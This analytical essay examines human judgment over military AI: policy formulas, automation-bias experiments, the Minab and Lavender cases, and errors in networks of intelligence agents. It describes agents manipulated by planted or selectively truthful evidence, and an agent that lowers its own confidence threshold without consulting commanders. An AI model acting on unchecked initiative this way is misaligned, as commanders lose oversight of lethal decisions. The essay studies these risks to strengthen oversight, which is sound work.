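The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so a single state cannot block its resolutions, but those resolutions are only recommendations. Its December 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons passed by 152 votes to 4. Russia and India were among the four states that voted against it. In 2025 the United States joined Russia in voting against the Assembly's resolution on these weapons.

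A resolution of December 2024 is more relevant to intelligence because it covers military AI as a whole and asked governments for their views on uses other than autonomous weapons. It affirms that international law applies throughout the life of a military AI system, which would include an agent that searches intercepts or ranks targets. It passed by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. The text does not specify what the law requires of an analyst who uses such an agent, which may help explain why so many states could support it.

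Governments have also met outside the UN, at summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. At the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a text with 20 principles. The endorsers included Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Canada, South Korea and Ukraine. The United States and China did not endorse it, although the United States had supported the previous summit's text in 2024. The principles include human responsibility, clear chains of command, risk assessment, testing and training. They are voluntary, but they cover intelligence and decision-support systems. A 2023 American declaration on responsible military use of AI also covers these systems, and 58 states had endorsed it by November 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service.

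The ICRC wants new binding rules for autonomous weapons, but for decision-support systems it relies mainly on existing law and good practice. In a 2024 report on the laws of war, it accepted that decision-support software could help commanders understand a situation and reduce harm to civilians. It insisted that the software should support human judgment without replacing it, and that the people who plan and decide on attacks remain responsible for applying the law. By this standard, if an analyst approves an assessment without seeing the sources, the officer who later authorises a strike must still take feasible steps to verify the target.

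### Comparing the formulas

| Position | Formula | What it covers | Whether it binds | Whether it reaches intelligence and decision support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Directive 3000.09 | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Weapons | Yes, within the Pentagon | No, unless the software is part of a weapon |
| Britain, weapons policy | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | Weapons that identify, select and attack targets | Government policy | No |
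| Britain, JSP 936 | "Appropriate human oversight" | All defence AI | Yes, within the ministry | Yes |
| Australia | Lawfulness, values-based principles and proportionate controls | All defence AI | Yes, within the defence department | Yes, without an operational standard |
| NATO | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care" | All defence AI | Political commitment | Yes |
| France | No fully autonomous machine outside human control may decide over life and death | Weapons | Government policy | No |
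| China | A ban on weapons with five features | Weapons | Diplomatic proposal | No |
| Russia | Human control in forms each state chooses | Weapons | Diplomatic position | No |
| Israel | Judgment through design, limits, planning and activation | Weapons | Diplomatic position | Only through a general statement that software aids analysts |
| India | Five principles of trustworthy AI | All defence AI | Internal guidance | Yes, without a principle of human control |
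| Geneva experts' report | "Control and human judgment" | Lethal autonomous weapons | No | Possibly, when the software works together with a weapon |
| 2026 summit | Human responsibility and clear chains of command | All military AI | No | Yes |

Many of the differences in the second column are only in wording. An officer who sets an armed drone's area, hours and type of target, studies its test results and keeps a way to switch it off could claim to satisfy nearly every formula in the table. "Involvement", "oversight", "judgment" and "control" suggest different amounts of human work, but the governments that use these words can mostly decide for themselves how much is appropriate. None of the formulas sets a minimum time for reviewing a target or specifies which evidence the reviewer must be able to open.

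Differences in scope affect what people have to do. JSP 936 requires a British team to assess the risks of a launcher classifier even if no weapon is attached to it, whereas the American directive applies only once the software becomes part of a weapon. A duty to keep an off switch also requires a communications link or a timer, and someone with the authority to use the switch. A compulsory limit on the number of attacks would require a weapon that has reached its limit to stop even when it detects another launcher.

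Whether a rule is binding matters less when the rule is vague. A treaty that required "appropriate" judgment would give a court little to enforce, while an internal order that a second officer examine every machine-selected target would immediately change how a headquarters works. A binding treaty would still make it harder for a government to drop its safeguards quietly.

For smaller allies, the formula they choose may matter less than the software they use. As The Cove's essay points out, Australian commanders who deploy with partners in practice follow whatever standard the partner has built into the targeting tool. If an American program shows only a label and a score, a commander whose Australian policy demands more evidence cannot get it in 90 seconds. Australia would have to insist on access to that evidence when it agreed to use the program.

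## Whether human reviewers exercise real judgment

An officer's signature does not show whether the officer weighed a machine's recommendation or simply approved it. When critics question the use of AI in the Iran war, American officials respond that humans make the decisions, which may be true even if officers approve every recommendation. NBC Palm Springs' *Pentagon Struggles with AI Limits as Iran War Intensifies* (2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth telling senators, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, has also said that people make the final decisions on strikes, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran*.

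Psychologists distinguish two errors caused by automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when an analyst at the port confirms a timber lorry as a launcher. In an error of omission, a person does nothing because the machine raised no alarm, as when a real launcher passes with the label "lorry". People can also reject good advice because it came from a machine, which researchers call algorithm aversion. A reviewer with real judgment would avoid all these errors, so a study that counts only one can mislead.

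### Aircraft, advice and second thoughts

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task. In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten partly hidden aircraft in pictures, with 10 or 7 seconds for each.

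After a participant answered, an adviser usually gave a recommendation, and the participant could change or keep the answer. The survey described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

Participants changed 23 per cent of their answers. When the adviser was an algorithm, the chance that they changed an answer varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. It was about 20 per cent for those with the least, 25 per cent for those with a little more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology.

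But the experiment counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. The participants were also poor at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to a tested adviser. The experiment therefore shows who is easily persuaded, but it is weaker evidence of who is persuaded wrongly.

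### West Point cadets

A follow-up study tested people closer to those who will do this work. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they focused on the easier pictures, where participants could check the advice against what they saw.

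The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. When the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. These rates still understate the problem, because they include trials in which the participant's first answer was already wrong. If accuracy was about the same as in practice (77 per cent for cadets and 52 per cent for civilians), wrong advice led the cadets to give up a correct answer roughly one time in nine, and the civilians one time in three.

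Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that distrust is the more common fault. That figure is doubtful. They say they selected trials in which the algorithm contradicted the participant's first answer, and they count 516 of these for the cadets. But 236 cadets each saw five easy pictures, and an algorithm gave advice in four of the nine conditions, so the expected number of trials with any algorithmic advice is only about 524. The count therefore seems to include trials in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who was right, heard the algorithm agree and kept the answer would count as having rejected good advice.

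The gap in following bad advice is better supported, though its cause is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in decision-making and AI may explain it. In their analysis, however, none of knowledge of AI, trust in AI or practice scores predicted the error once they controlled for which group a person belonged to. Selection or motivation may have helped the cadets as much as teaching did. The two surveys also took place three years apart, one before the release of ChatGPT and one after.

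One result does look like judgment. When an adviser was described as well tested, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often as when it was described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was a person or a machine made little difference. The young civilians hardly responded to the description.

### From the test to the headquarters

Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Its subjects were students looking at drawings of aircraft. An analyst reviewing an AI agent's draft has a harder task than those students did, in at least three ways.

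The experiment's participants had the evidence in front of them, whereas an analyst may see only a summary of an intercept, with no picture to check it against. Participants also gave their own answer before they heard the advice. Maven's analysts see the label first, and Wood says this order encourages people to defer. Because participants always received advice before they could act, the experiment could not measure errors of omission, such as missing a launcher that the software has labelled a lorry.

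A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more of these errors with a machine that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. An analyst who has confirmed 300 correct labels in a row has learned to see checking as a waste of time. The test gave wrong advice about half the time, which would keep the cadets alert. A good classifier is rarely wrong, so the rate in a headquarters could be well above the cadets' 8.3 per cent.

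*AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) reports, from earlier research, that people in high-stakes operations accept automated recommendations 60 to 80 per cent of the time even when these are demonstrably wrong. That is several times the rate for either group in the aircraft test. Part of the difference may come from what is counted, since accepting a wrong recommendation includes cases where the person would have made the same mistake alone. The rate probably also varies between tasks such as translating intercepts, labelling vehicles and approving strikes.

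### The Air Force's planning trials

The U.S. Air Force compared officers with software at a different task in a series of 2025 trials called DASH, held at its battle-management laboratory in Nevada. Both received the same problems and had to propose which aircraft, sensors and weapons to use. After one round, Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said that people had taken about 16 minutes to produce three options, while the software had produced ten in about eight seconds. He added that some of the software's options were not workable.

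The machines' advantage was clearer in a later round. The Air Force reported that 97 per cent of the best program's options were viable and tactically valid. The officers took about 19 minutes, and only 48 per cent of their options met the same standard.

This result seriously challenges the assumption that a human planner is the safe choice, but it has limits. The Air Force compared its officers with the best program, not the average one, and it was judging software it hopes to use. The target was also given, and a tactically perfect plan to attack the vehicle on the forest road is still a mistake if the vehicle is a timber lorry.

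The trials also do not show how well an officer can pick out the 3 per cent of options that are bad. An officer can think through each of three options, but will probably sort hundreds of them by the software's own ranking, and the bad ones will be rare enough for the officer's attention to lapse.

### Eighty-six seconds

Dividing the 86,400 seconds in the first day of the Iran war by its 1,000 targets gives one target every 86 seconds on average. If ten reviewers worked in parallel, each target could have had about 14 minutes of one person's time. Over the whole 38-day campaign of 13,000 targets, the pace was slower:

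| Period | Average interval between targets | Time per target with 10 reviewers on duty | With 20 on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours, 1,000 targets | 86 seconds | 14 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 38 days, 13,000 targets | 4 minutes 13 seconds | 42 minutes | 84 minutes |

These averages generously assume that reviewers take no breaks, targets arrive evenly, and one person's review is enough. If two people must examine each target, the times halve. The number of reviewers is also a guess, because the Pentagon has not published it.

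The real times may also have been much longer, because staffs prepare folders on fixed targets such as bases and depots months before a war, and much of the first day's list could have been reviewed well beforehand. The calculation is most informative about targets found or changed during the fighting. For those, 14 minutes is enough to open recent images and look for signs of civilians, but hardly enough to trace where each report came from.

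Early review is also risky, because a target folder that was accurate when an analyst approved it can be wrong by the day of the attack.

### The school in Minab

That may be what happened in Minab, in southern Iran, where a strike hit a girls' school. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that about 120 children were killed. Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections* reports 155 deaths, but that figure includes staff, so the two need not conflict.

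It is less clear what caused the deaths. US officials have told the press that outdated intelligence listed the school as a military site. According to Newsweek, people also ignored warnings and relied too heavily on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

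On 11 March, a group of senators wrote to Hegseth about the bombing, in a letter cited by ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group). By 26 November the Pentagon had still not released its findings. The public therefore does not know whether software proposed the school as a target, who reviewed it and for how long, or how old the reviewer's images were.

Each reported cause would mean something different for human review. If the database was out of date, a careful analyst could have checked the target against the record, found a match, and approved it in good faith. If people raised warnings that others ignored, somebody did exercise judgment, but the organisation failed to act on it. Only the third cause, too much trust in AI, is automation bias. The findings are needed before Minab can be treated as proof that reviewers had become rubber stamps, though it is often used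 that way.

Palantir's denial is compatible with the first cause, because software can display an old record exactly as someone entered it. But a designer decides whether and how prominently the screen shows when the record was last checked, and a reviewer with only a few minutes depends on that choice.

Investigators may not be able to reconstruct every such case. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, an opinion article in Tech Policy Press, reports that when people asked about civilian deaths in reported AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024, the department said it was not possible to determine whether AI had been used. Without a record of the software's recommendations, nobody can tell whether a reviewer accepted them too easily.

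### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The most specific allegation about review times comes from the April 2024 report on Lavender by +972 and Local Call. One Israeli intelligence officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each person the system marked, reviewed dozens of people a day, and added nothing except "a stamp of approval". Officers said the main check was that the target was a man. They also said the army had approved the system for wide use after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding it right about 90 per cent of the time.

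If those numbers are accurate, an error rate of 10 per cent across 37,000 marked people would mean about 3,700 were wrongly marked, though the army did not attack everyone on the list. Checking a target's sex would catch a woman marked by mistake but miss a civilian man who shared a militant's name or had been given a militant's old phone.

The army denied this account, saying its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition. The army's description of its directives and the officers' account of what they did can both be accurate, because the officers may not have followed the directives.

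Kahn and colleagues side with the army on one point, writing in a footnote that the early reports of decisions in seconds were "likely incorrect" and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence human commanders had accepted. They rely on a December 2024 article in the *Washington Post*, which is thin support for dismissing testimony from officers who used the system. But the footnote raises an important alternative. If commanders knew of a 10 per cent error rate and ordered their staff to proceed, the analysts were following policy, and training them to be more sceptical would have changed little.

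Neither side has released logs that would show how long analysts spent on each name. The 20-second figure remains a serious allegation from a participant, and it may describe only one team at one stage of the war.

### The September hearing

These cases came before members of Congress on 16 September 2026, at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that cannot write legislation. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. The hearing notice named decision-support systems as well as autonomous targeting tools.

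Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control when AI recommends targets and shortens the time to intervene, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) had already called in June for a moratorium until, among other things, the speed and scale of military systems stay within "the cognitive capacities of users".

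The panel leaned towards human-rights organisations, and it based its warning on how people generally behave under time pressure, without new measurements of military reviewers. Still, the proposed standard has the merit of limiting the flow of work, whereas a rule that only requires a signature puts no cap on the number of targets.

### Unaided people also make mistakes

Supporters of these tools reply that officers deciding without them may be frightened or poorly informed. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Kahn and colleagues say the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft and the crew rejected its output. The Navy's investigation supports the slightly narrower claim that the system's data showed the aircraft climbing, while frightened crew members reported that it was descending towards them. On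 either account, the crew would have done better to rely on the system.

More time doesn't guarantee a better decision either. In August 2021 an American team in Kabul watched a white car for about eight hours, decided its driver was preparing a bombing, and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Nobody has suggested that an algorithm misled the team, and the Air Force's inspector general found that confirmation bias contributed, meaning the team read each new event as support for what it already believed.

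Horowitz and Kahn, however, cite two accidents in 2003 involving Patriot air-defence batteries, in which three friendly airmen died. An automated system made the first error, and crews habitually left decisions to its automatic settings.

Joseph Votel, a retired general, told Task & Purpose that he favours using AI in target selection because it can go through huge amounts of data much faster than people can. In the same article, David Deptula, another retired general, who planned the air campaign of the 1991 Gulf War, distinguished between AI "supporting the kill chain" and AI controlling it. That distinction becomes less clear if reviewers approve everything the software recommends.

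Anecdotes can't show which of these positions is right, because people remember the disasters and not the thousands of ordinary decisions. Experiments outside the military suggest that adding a person doesn't automatically improve results. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 such experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve performance when the person was better alone and to reduce it when the AI was.

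A fair military test would use serving analysts and real cases whose answers investigators have since established. It would need four groups:

- analysts who work without the software
- the software without analysts
- analysts who see the software's answer first
- analysts who record their own answer first

The experiment should have the same rate of wrong answers and the same time limits as real operations. The researchers would count lorries called launchers separately from launchers called lorries, since a system could reduce one error by increasing the other. If the second group made fewer errors of both kinds than the third, the reviewer in ordinary use would be making results worse, and accountability would be the only reason to keep one. If the fourth group did best, the order of work would matter more than whether a person was present.

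In the field, a headquarters could start with its own approval records, but it could tell little from the approval rate alone. Approving 95 per cent of nominations is good work if 95 per cent are sound, but disastrous if only 70 per cent are. The staff would have to give a random sample of approved targets to a second team that doesn't know the first decision.

### Training, scores and a first answer

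Armed forces choose training more readily than any other remedy. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines accidents with cars, airliners and air-defence systems, and recommends training together with better design and procedures. The West Point results are encouraging but can't show that training caused the difference. An academy could find out cheaply by testing cadets before and after a course and comparing them with a group that takes the course later. Horowitz and Kahn's curve gives a reason to run this test, because a short introduction to AI might move complete beginners to the level of knowledge at which people are most easily persuaded.

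Another approach is to show how confident the machine is. The cadets used information about how well the adviser had been tested, which is different from a score of 0.94 beside a label. A score helps only if it is calibrated, so that about 94 in 100 labels with that score are right. ARI gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would not work well on Russia or Germany because the landscape is different. Such a model can give high scores to wrong answers. Staff near the port would need to check the scores against local images before anyone relied on them.

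Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that explanations of AI output can increase misplaced trust when they are simple or demand too much effort, especially among people who know little about AI. The designs that worked best made users engage critically with the output and verify it themselves.

Requiring an independent answer first does this directly. At the port, the analyst would write "launcher", "lorry" or "cannot tell" before the software revealed its label, and a second analyst would settle disagreements. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several designs of this general kind with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. The designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people liked the most effective ones least. Officers in a hurry would probably find ways around them. The method also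 does not always work, because every participant in the aircraft test committed to an answer first and some still abandoned a correct one.

Reviewers also have to have independent evidence. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports on a bill about human authority over autonomous weapons, which House members Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced in July 2026. The bill would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. This would have helped with a classifier's mistake on the forest road. It might have done nothing at Minab, because an old entry in an intelligence database is also a non-AI source. The rule would be stronger if the second source also had to be recent and different from the one the software used.

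ARI proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for urgent defence and a waiver for commanders. Five seconds may be enough to stop an obvious blunder, but it is less time than participants had to look at three features of an aircraft, and too short for anyone to check the origin of an intelligence report. In a separate letter to Congress, *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), ARI asks for enough time and information for genuine judgment, which is a better standard but harder to write into law.

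Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want commanders to record their reasoning in prose, colleagues to challenge it, and staffs to log where bias may have entered. These proposals have no trial results. Written reasons would be hard to produce for a target nobody had examined, unless a language model wrote them, which it could now do in seconds.

Airports test attention more cheaply by occasionally showing security staff false images of weapons inside real bags on their X-ray screens and telling supervisors how many each screener catches. An intelligence staff could insert images of known lorries labelled "launcher", and known launchers labelled "lorry", into a training copy of the analyst's queue. This would measure whether analysts notice missed launchers as well as false alarms, and it might keep them alert because they would know that some labels were deliberately wrong. The staff must keep the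 planted cases from reaching anyone who could fire on the vehicles.

All of this slows down work that the armed forces bought the software to speed up. If an independent check of one target takes 30 minutes, ten reviewers on duty around the clock can examine 480 targets a day, fewer than half the number struck on the first day in Iran. A commander who wanted every new target checked that way would have to find more reviewers or strike fewer targets.

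## Errors and initiative in networks of agents

Even a reviewer who has half an hour for each target depends on what the software shows. In a network of agents, one agent's output becomes the next agent's input, so a mistake can pass through several agents and then look like confirmation. The agents also choose which records to search and which sensors to move, and so determine much of what the reviewer sees.

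### One report counted three times

Suppose one in ten of the long vehicles on the forest road near the port is a missile launcher and the rest are timber lorries. A classifier labels 90 per cent of the launchers "launcher", but it also gives that label to 10 per cent of the lorries. The label is therefore nine times as likely for a launcher as for a lorry, which statisticians call a likelihood ratio of nine. Out of 100 vehicles, the classifier gives the label to 9 of the 10 launchers and 9 of the 90 lorries, so a vehicle with the label has a 50 per cent chance of being a launcher.

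Odds make the sum shorter. Before any report the odds are 1 to 9, and each new piece of evidence this strong multiplies them by 9. Now suppose an informant hears of the satellite warning and repeats it, and an allied bulletin repeats the informant. An agent that takes these for three independent reports will multiply three times:

| Times the agent counts the report | Odds of a launcher | Probability |
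|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Once | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Twice | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Three times | 81 to 1 | 98.8% |

After the first report, the correct figure stays at 50 per cent, because the informant and the bulletin would be just as likely to repeat the label for the nine lorries. If a commander allows attacks at 90 per cent, one repetition is enough to reach that threshold, and half the vehicles that aircraft then attack will be lorries.

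Engineers who combine data from separate sensors call this error "rumor propagation" or "data incest." *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) explains that exact methods of avoiding it must track the pedigree of every item, which becomes cumbersome in a complicated network. AI agents can also create the loop on their own. For example, one agent files a draft assessment in the archive, and another later finds it in a search and cites it as a further source.

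Stronger language models are less likely to present a claim as fact when several reports repeat it from one weak source. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) gave twelve models sets of five web pages on invented subjects. All the pages in a set traced back to one weak source, such as an anonymous guess. Seven models presented the claim as established fact in 29 to 96 per cent of cases. The other five, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, did so in at most 5 per cent. Some of that caution depended on how doubtful the original source sounded. When every page had the same neutral tone and only the citations revealed the common origin, just three of the twelve models changed their answers decisively. This harder test is more relevant to military intelligence because military reports tend to be neutral in tone.

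Smaller models tend to treat even identical copies of a report as separate confirmations. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) gave four models false claims about invented people. One small model, phi4, accepted 21 per cent of the claims after a single report and 90 per cent after three reprints. A note explaining that the reprints came from one source stopped Gemini 2.5 Pro from accepting any, but made no significant difference to the two smallest models. Units that expect jamming may prefer small models that run on their own computers, but these are the models most likely to be misled by copies.

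### Why a summary hides the error

When an agent tells a reviewer at the port that "three reports indicate a launcher," it could be describing three separate sightings or one sighting and two copies. Bara (2026) proves in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* that no rule can reliably distinguish these cases using only the reports, because identical reports justify different conclusions depending on their origin. With two reports, the reviewer should put the probability of a launcher at 90 per cent if they are independent and 50 per cent if one copies the other. A reviewer who settles on 70 per cent will be 20 points out in either case.

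The wording of reports also does little to show how many sources they come from. Bara tested a program that groups reports by how similar their wording is. Rewording four reports changed the program's count of sources by 1.4 on average, while replacing one real source with four changed it by only 0.04. Metales and colleagues found that a search for copied text matched 92 per cent of lightly edited news reprints to their originals, but none of the 200 articles that a language model had reworded. Agents reword most of what they pass on, so copies in their network will seldom be recognisable from the text.

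### What a record of sources has to contain

Even when a model detects weak or circular sourcing, its summary may leave this out. When Jiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly about the sources, it identified such sourcing in 97 of 100 cases. They then had it answer from its own written summary, without the pages, and it described the claim as established in 76 of the 100 cases. Attaching its verdict on the sources as a separate label cut that number to 3.

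The label had as much influence when it was wrong. In a further test with a poor model doing the labelling, the models that received a mistaken label treated the claim as established in 159 of 164 cases. A label reading "three independent sources" is therefore not enough, and the reviewer needs a record that he or she, or a cleared colleague, can open. It should contain at least the following:

- **The original observation.** This means the sensor or person, the time and the place, with an identifier that stays the same however often agents reword the report.
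- **Every step since.** The record names the agent, model version or person that translated, summarised or combined the material, and what each of them had in front of them.
- **Observation and inference.** A reader can tell what the source reported from the connections an agent added.
- **Overlap.** The record gives the number of independent originals and says which reports share part of their evidence.
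- **Contrary evidence.** It lists what the agent found and left out, and which questions are still open.

Reports from the same source can overlap to different degrees. Two analysts who study the same photograph separately are not independent, but the second may notice something the first missed. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) used a simple model to calculate how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source are equivalent to. The answer is three if their errors are unrelated, 1.7 if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, about 1.3 at a correlation of 0.6, and one if the reports are exact copies. An instruction to count each source once therefore discards evidence in every case except the last. Two strong models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, followed that instruction perfectly and moved further from the correct answer when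 the errors were unrelated.

A record also lets staff withdraw bad intelligence. After the CIA concluded that the Iraqi informant known as Curveball was unreliable, it retracted more than 100 reports that rested on his information. A network of agents could produce that many reports in a morning, and staff could find them all only if each one included its original source's identifier.

Bara points out that records can show a known common origin but cannot rule out an unknown one, such as two informants who heard the same rumour in a café. People can also falsify records. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, add that tracing an output to its data does not justify an action morally. That is true, but an officer making that moral judgment still needs to know whether there were three sightings or one.

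### Agents with the same blind spot

Agents can catch one another's errors only if they misidentify different vehicles. Suppose each of three agents misses one launcher in ten. All three will miss the same launcher one time in a thousand if their mistakes are unrelated. But if they all run on the same model, and it mistakes a certain camouflage pattern for a load of timber, the rate could be as high as one in ten, and the reviewer would see all three agents identify the launcher as a lorry.

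Bara measured this effect by having a small language model estimate the revenue of fictional companies from short memos. With one reading, statistical ranges meant to contain the true figure 95 per cent of the time did so 94 per cent of the time. When Bara combined 32 readings of the same memo as if they were independent, the ranges became far too narrow and contained the true figure only 26 per cent of the time. The model kept making similar errors, with a correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean identical errors. Correcting for both the shared memo and the shared errors brought coverage back to about 95 per cent. The experiment covered one model and one kind of arithmetic, so the exact correlation is little guide to errors in reading satellite images, but the results show how quickly repeated readings can create false confidence.

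Buying models from several companies may help less than it seems. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Those figures probably overstate the models' common flaws, since a surprising event makes even unrelated forecasters wrong in the same direction. Still, the companies train their models on much of the same public text. At the port, a radar image would be a better check on a photograph than a second model's analysis of the same photograph.

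### Planted and misleading information

An enemy can exploit all these weaknesses. Armies have long built dummy launchers and fed false stories to informants, and a network that counts repetitions as confirmation will strengthen a false story without further effort from the enemy. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026), Annett and Giordano describe corrupted data and manipulated models as ways to damage a commander's judgment without a physical attack, and call on planners to protect both the data and the models.

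True items can mislead an agent, so checking each one for forgery would not be enough. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, tested fourteen models on 1,090 rumours from six news events. The agents read selections of truthful fragments that did not establish the rumour. Twelve models accepted the rumour more than 65 per cent of the time. In one case, the fragments placed a police officer near the start of an attack and later reported his death, and the agent concluded that he had been the first victim. Some of the rumours may have been true, so the figure measures unjustified belief rather than error. At the port, genuine pictures of a fuel lorry, a closed road and a group of soldiers could lead an agent to report a launcher that nobody had seen.

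Extra reviewers did not solve the problem, as acceptance stayed above 50 per cent when five agents voted or another model reviewed the same evidence. A program that checked whether any single item directly supported the conclusion did better, improving the accuracy of the models' decisions by 5.6 to 29 percentage points. This is a good reason to record observations separately from inferences.

### The argument against agents in the kill chain

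Good records and varied models would make a network more accurate, but they might not make it acceptable. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that armed forces cannot justify some agents in lethal settings at all. Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, is concerned with agents that run on language models and do data fusion or battle management in the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. The argument runs as follows:

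1. These agents are useful because they show initiative, interpret unstructured information, break goals into smaller ones and keep a changing memory.
2. Each of those features moves decisions from people to software.
3. Human judgment in the kill chain means something only if it helps to explain why a strike happened.
4. The gathering and combining of intelligence is usually a main reason why one target was struck and not another.
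5. If agents do that work, the remaining human judgment explains too little, so their use is incompatible with the human judgment and control that international proposals require.

Davidovic does not object to every agent, and acknowledges that there was no public evidence that Lattice, the battle-management product used as the paper's main example, ran on a language model. But the concern is not purely hypothetical. The paper also quotes the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which planned to use agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

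### How well the premises hold

Initiative includes deciding when to ask a person. Davidovic imagines an agent that remembers how the shade of trees once changed a vehicle's colour, and therefore accepts a lower level of confidence without consulting anyone. Davidovic argues that even a written rule about when to seek help would need a language model to interpret it. This is true of an instruction such as "ask if unsure", but not of a separate program that blocks every satellite request until an officer approves it, which requires no interpretation. However, such a program cannot detect that an agent has stopped searching too early.

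An agent's interpretation is harder to reverse. If a radar records a vehicle at 45 miles per hour and a camera records one at 38, an agent may conclude that both detected the same vehicle at slightly different moments. If the agent is wrong, one of two vehicles will be missing from the map. Commanders have always relied on intelligence officers' interpretations without being thought to lose control. But an officer can answer for an interpretation, and a colleague can re-examine the evidence and reach a different one. Agents threaten that re-examination only if they work too fast or keep too poor a record for anyone to repeat their reasoning.

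Whether the premise about goals holds depends on how often they change. An agent ordered to keep control of the air over a sector divides the order into smaller tasks, then reorders them when an unknown aircraft appears. Human subordinates do the same under mission command. An officer who approves the task list before work begins keeps most of the judgment, but if the agent rewrites the list every few minutes, Davidovic is right to worry that it has replaced the commander's intent with its own version.

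Memory is the easiest feature to remove. An agent might raise the threat level of a quiet area because a similar radar pattern once came before an ambush. An officer who does not know about that memory cannot tell whether the agent has noticed a real threat or made a mistake. Staff can clear the memory after each task, which loses some useful lessons but removes any planted report the agent has stored.

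The argument depends mostly on its third premise. Davidovic says in one place that human judgment must be a key part of the explanation, and in another that it must be at least a part. Only the stronger version rules the agents out. The weaker one is easy to satisfy, since the commander's decision to treat launchers as targets helps to explain any strike on one.

Davidovic defends it with a comparison. A police officer tells a prosecutor that a suspect was near a murder and owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect was elsewhere. The prosecutor charges an innocent person, mainly because of that omission. The comparison works well against the claim that a human decision at the end is always sufficient. But many legal systems deal with this danger by letting the police gather evidence and requiring them to disclose any that favours the accused. Requiring an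 agent to show its contrary evidence would give the commander a similar safeguard, although the agent might reject thousands of images in an hour, and someone would need time to look at a sample.

Davidovic also doubts that people can oversee such agents directly, because anything fast enough to follow them would have to be another agent. This argument is convincing if oversight means watching every step. A headquarters could instead make the agents stop after a set number of handovers, as the port profile does. This slows the agents, but a force can often accept the delay when the target is a parked lorry.

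Giving agents narrower tasks avoids much of the objection but also removes much of their appeal. An agent that translates intercepts and lists every sighting with its source, but has no lasting memory and no control over sensors, leaves the interpretation to an analyst.

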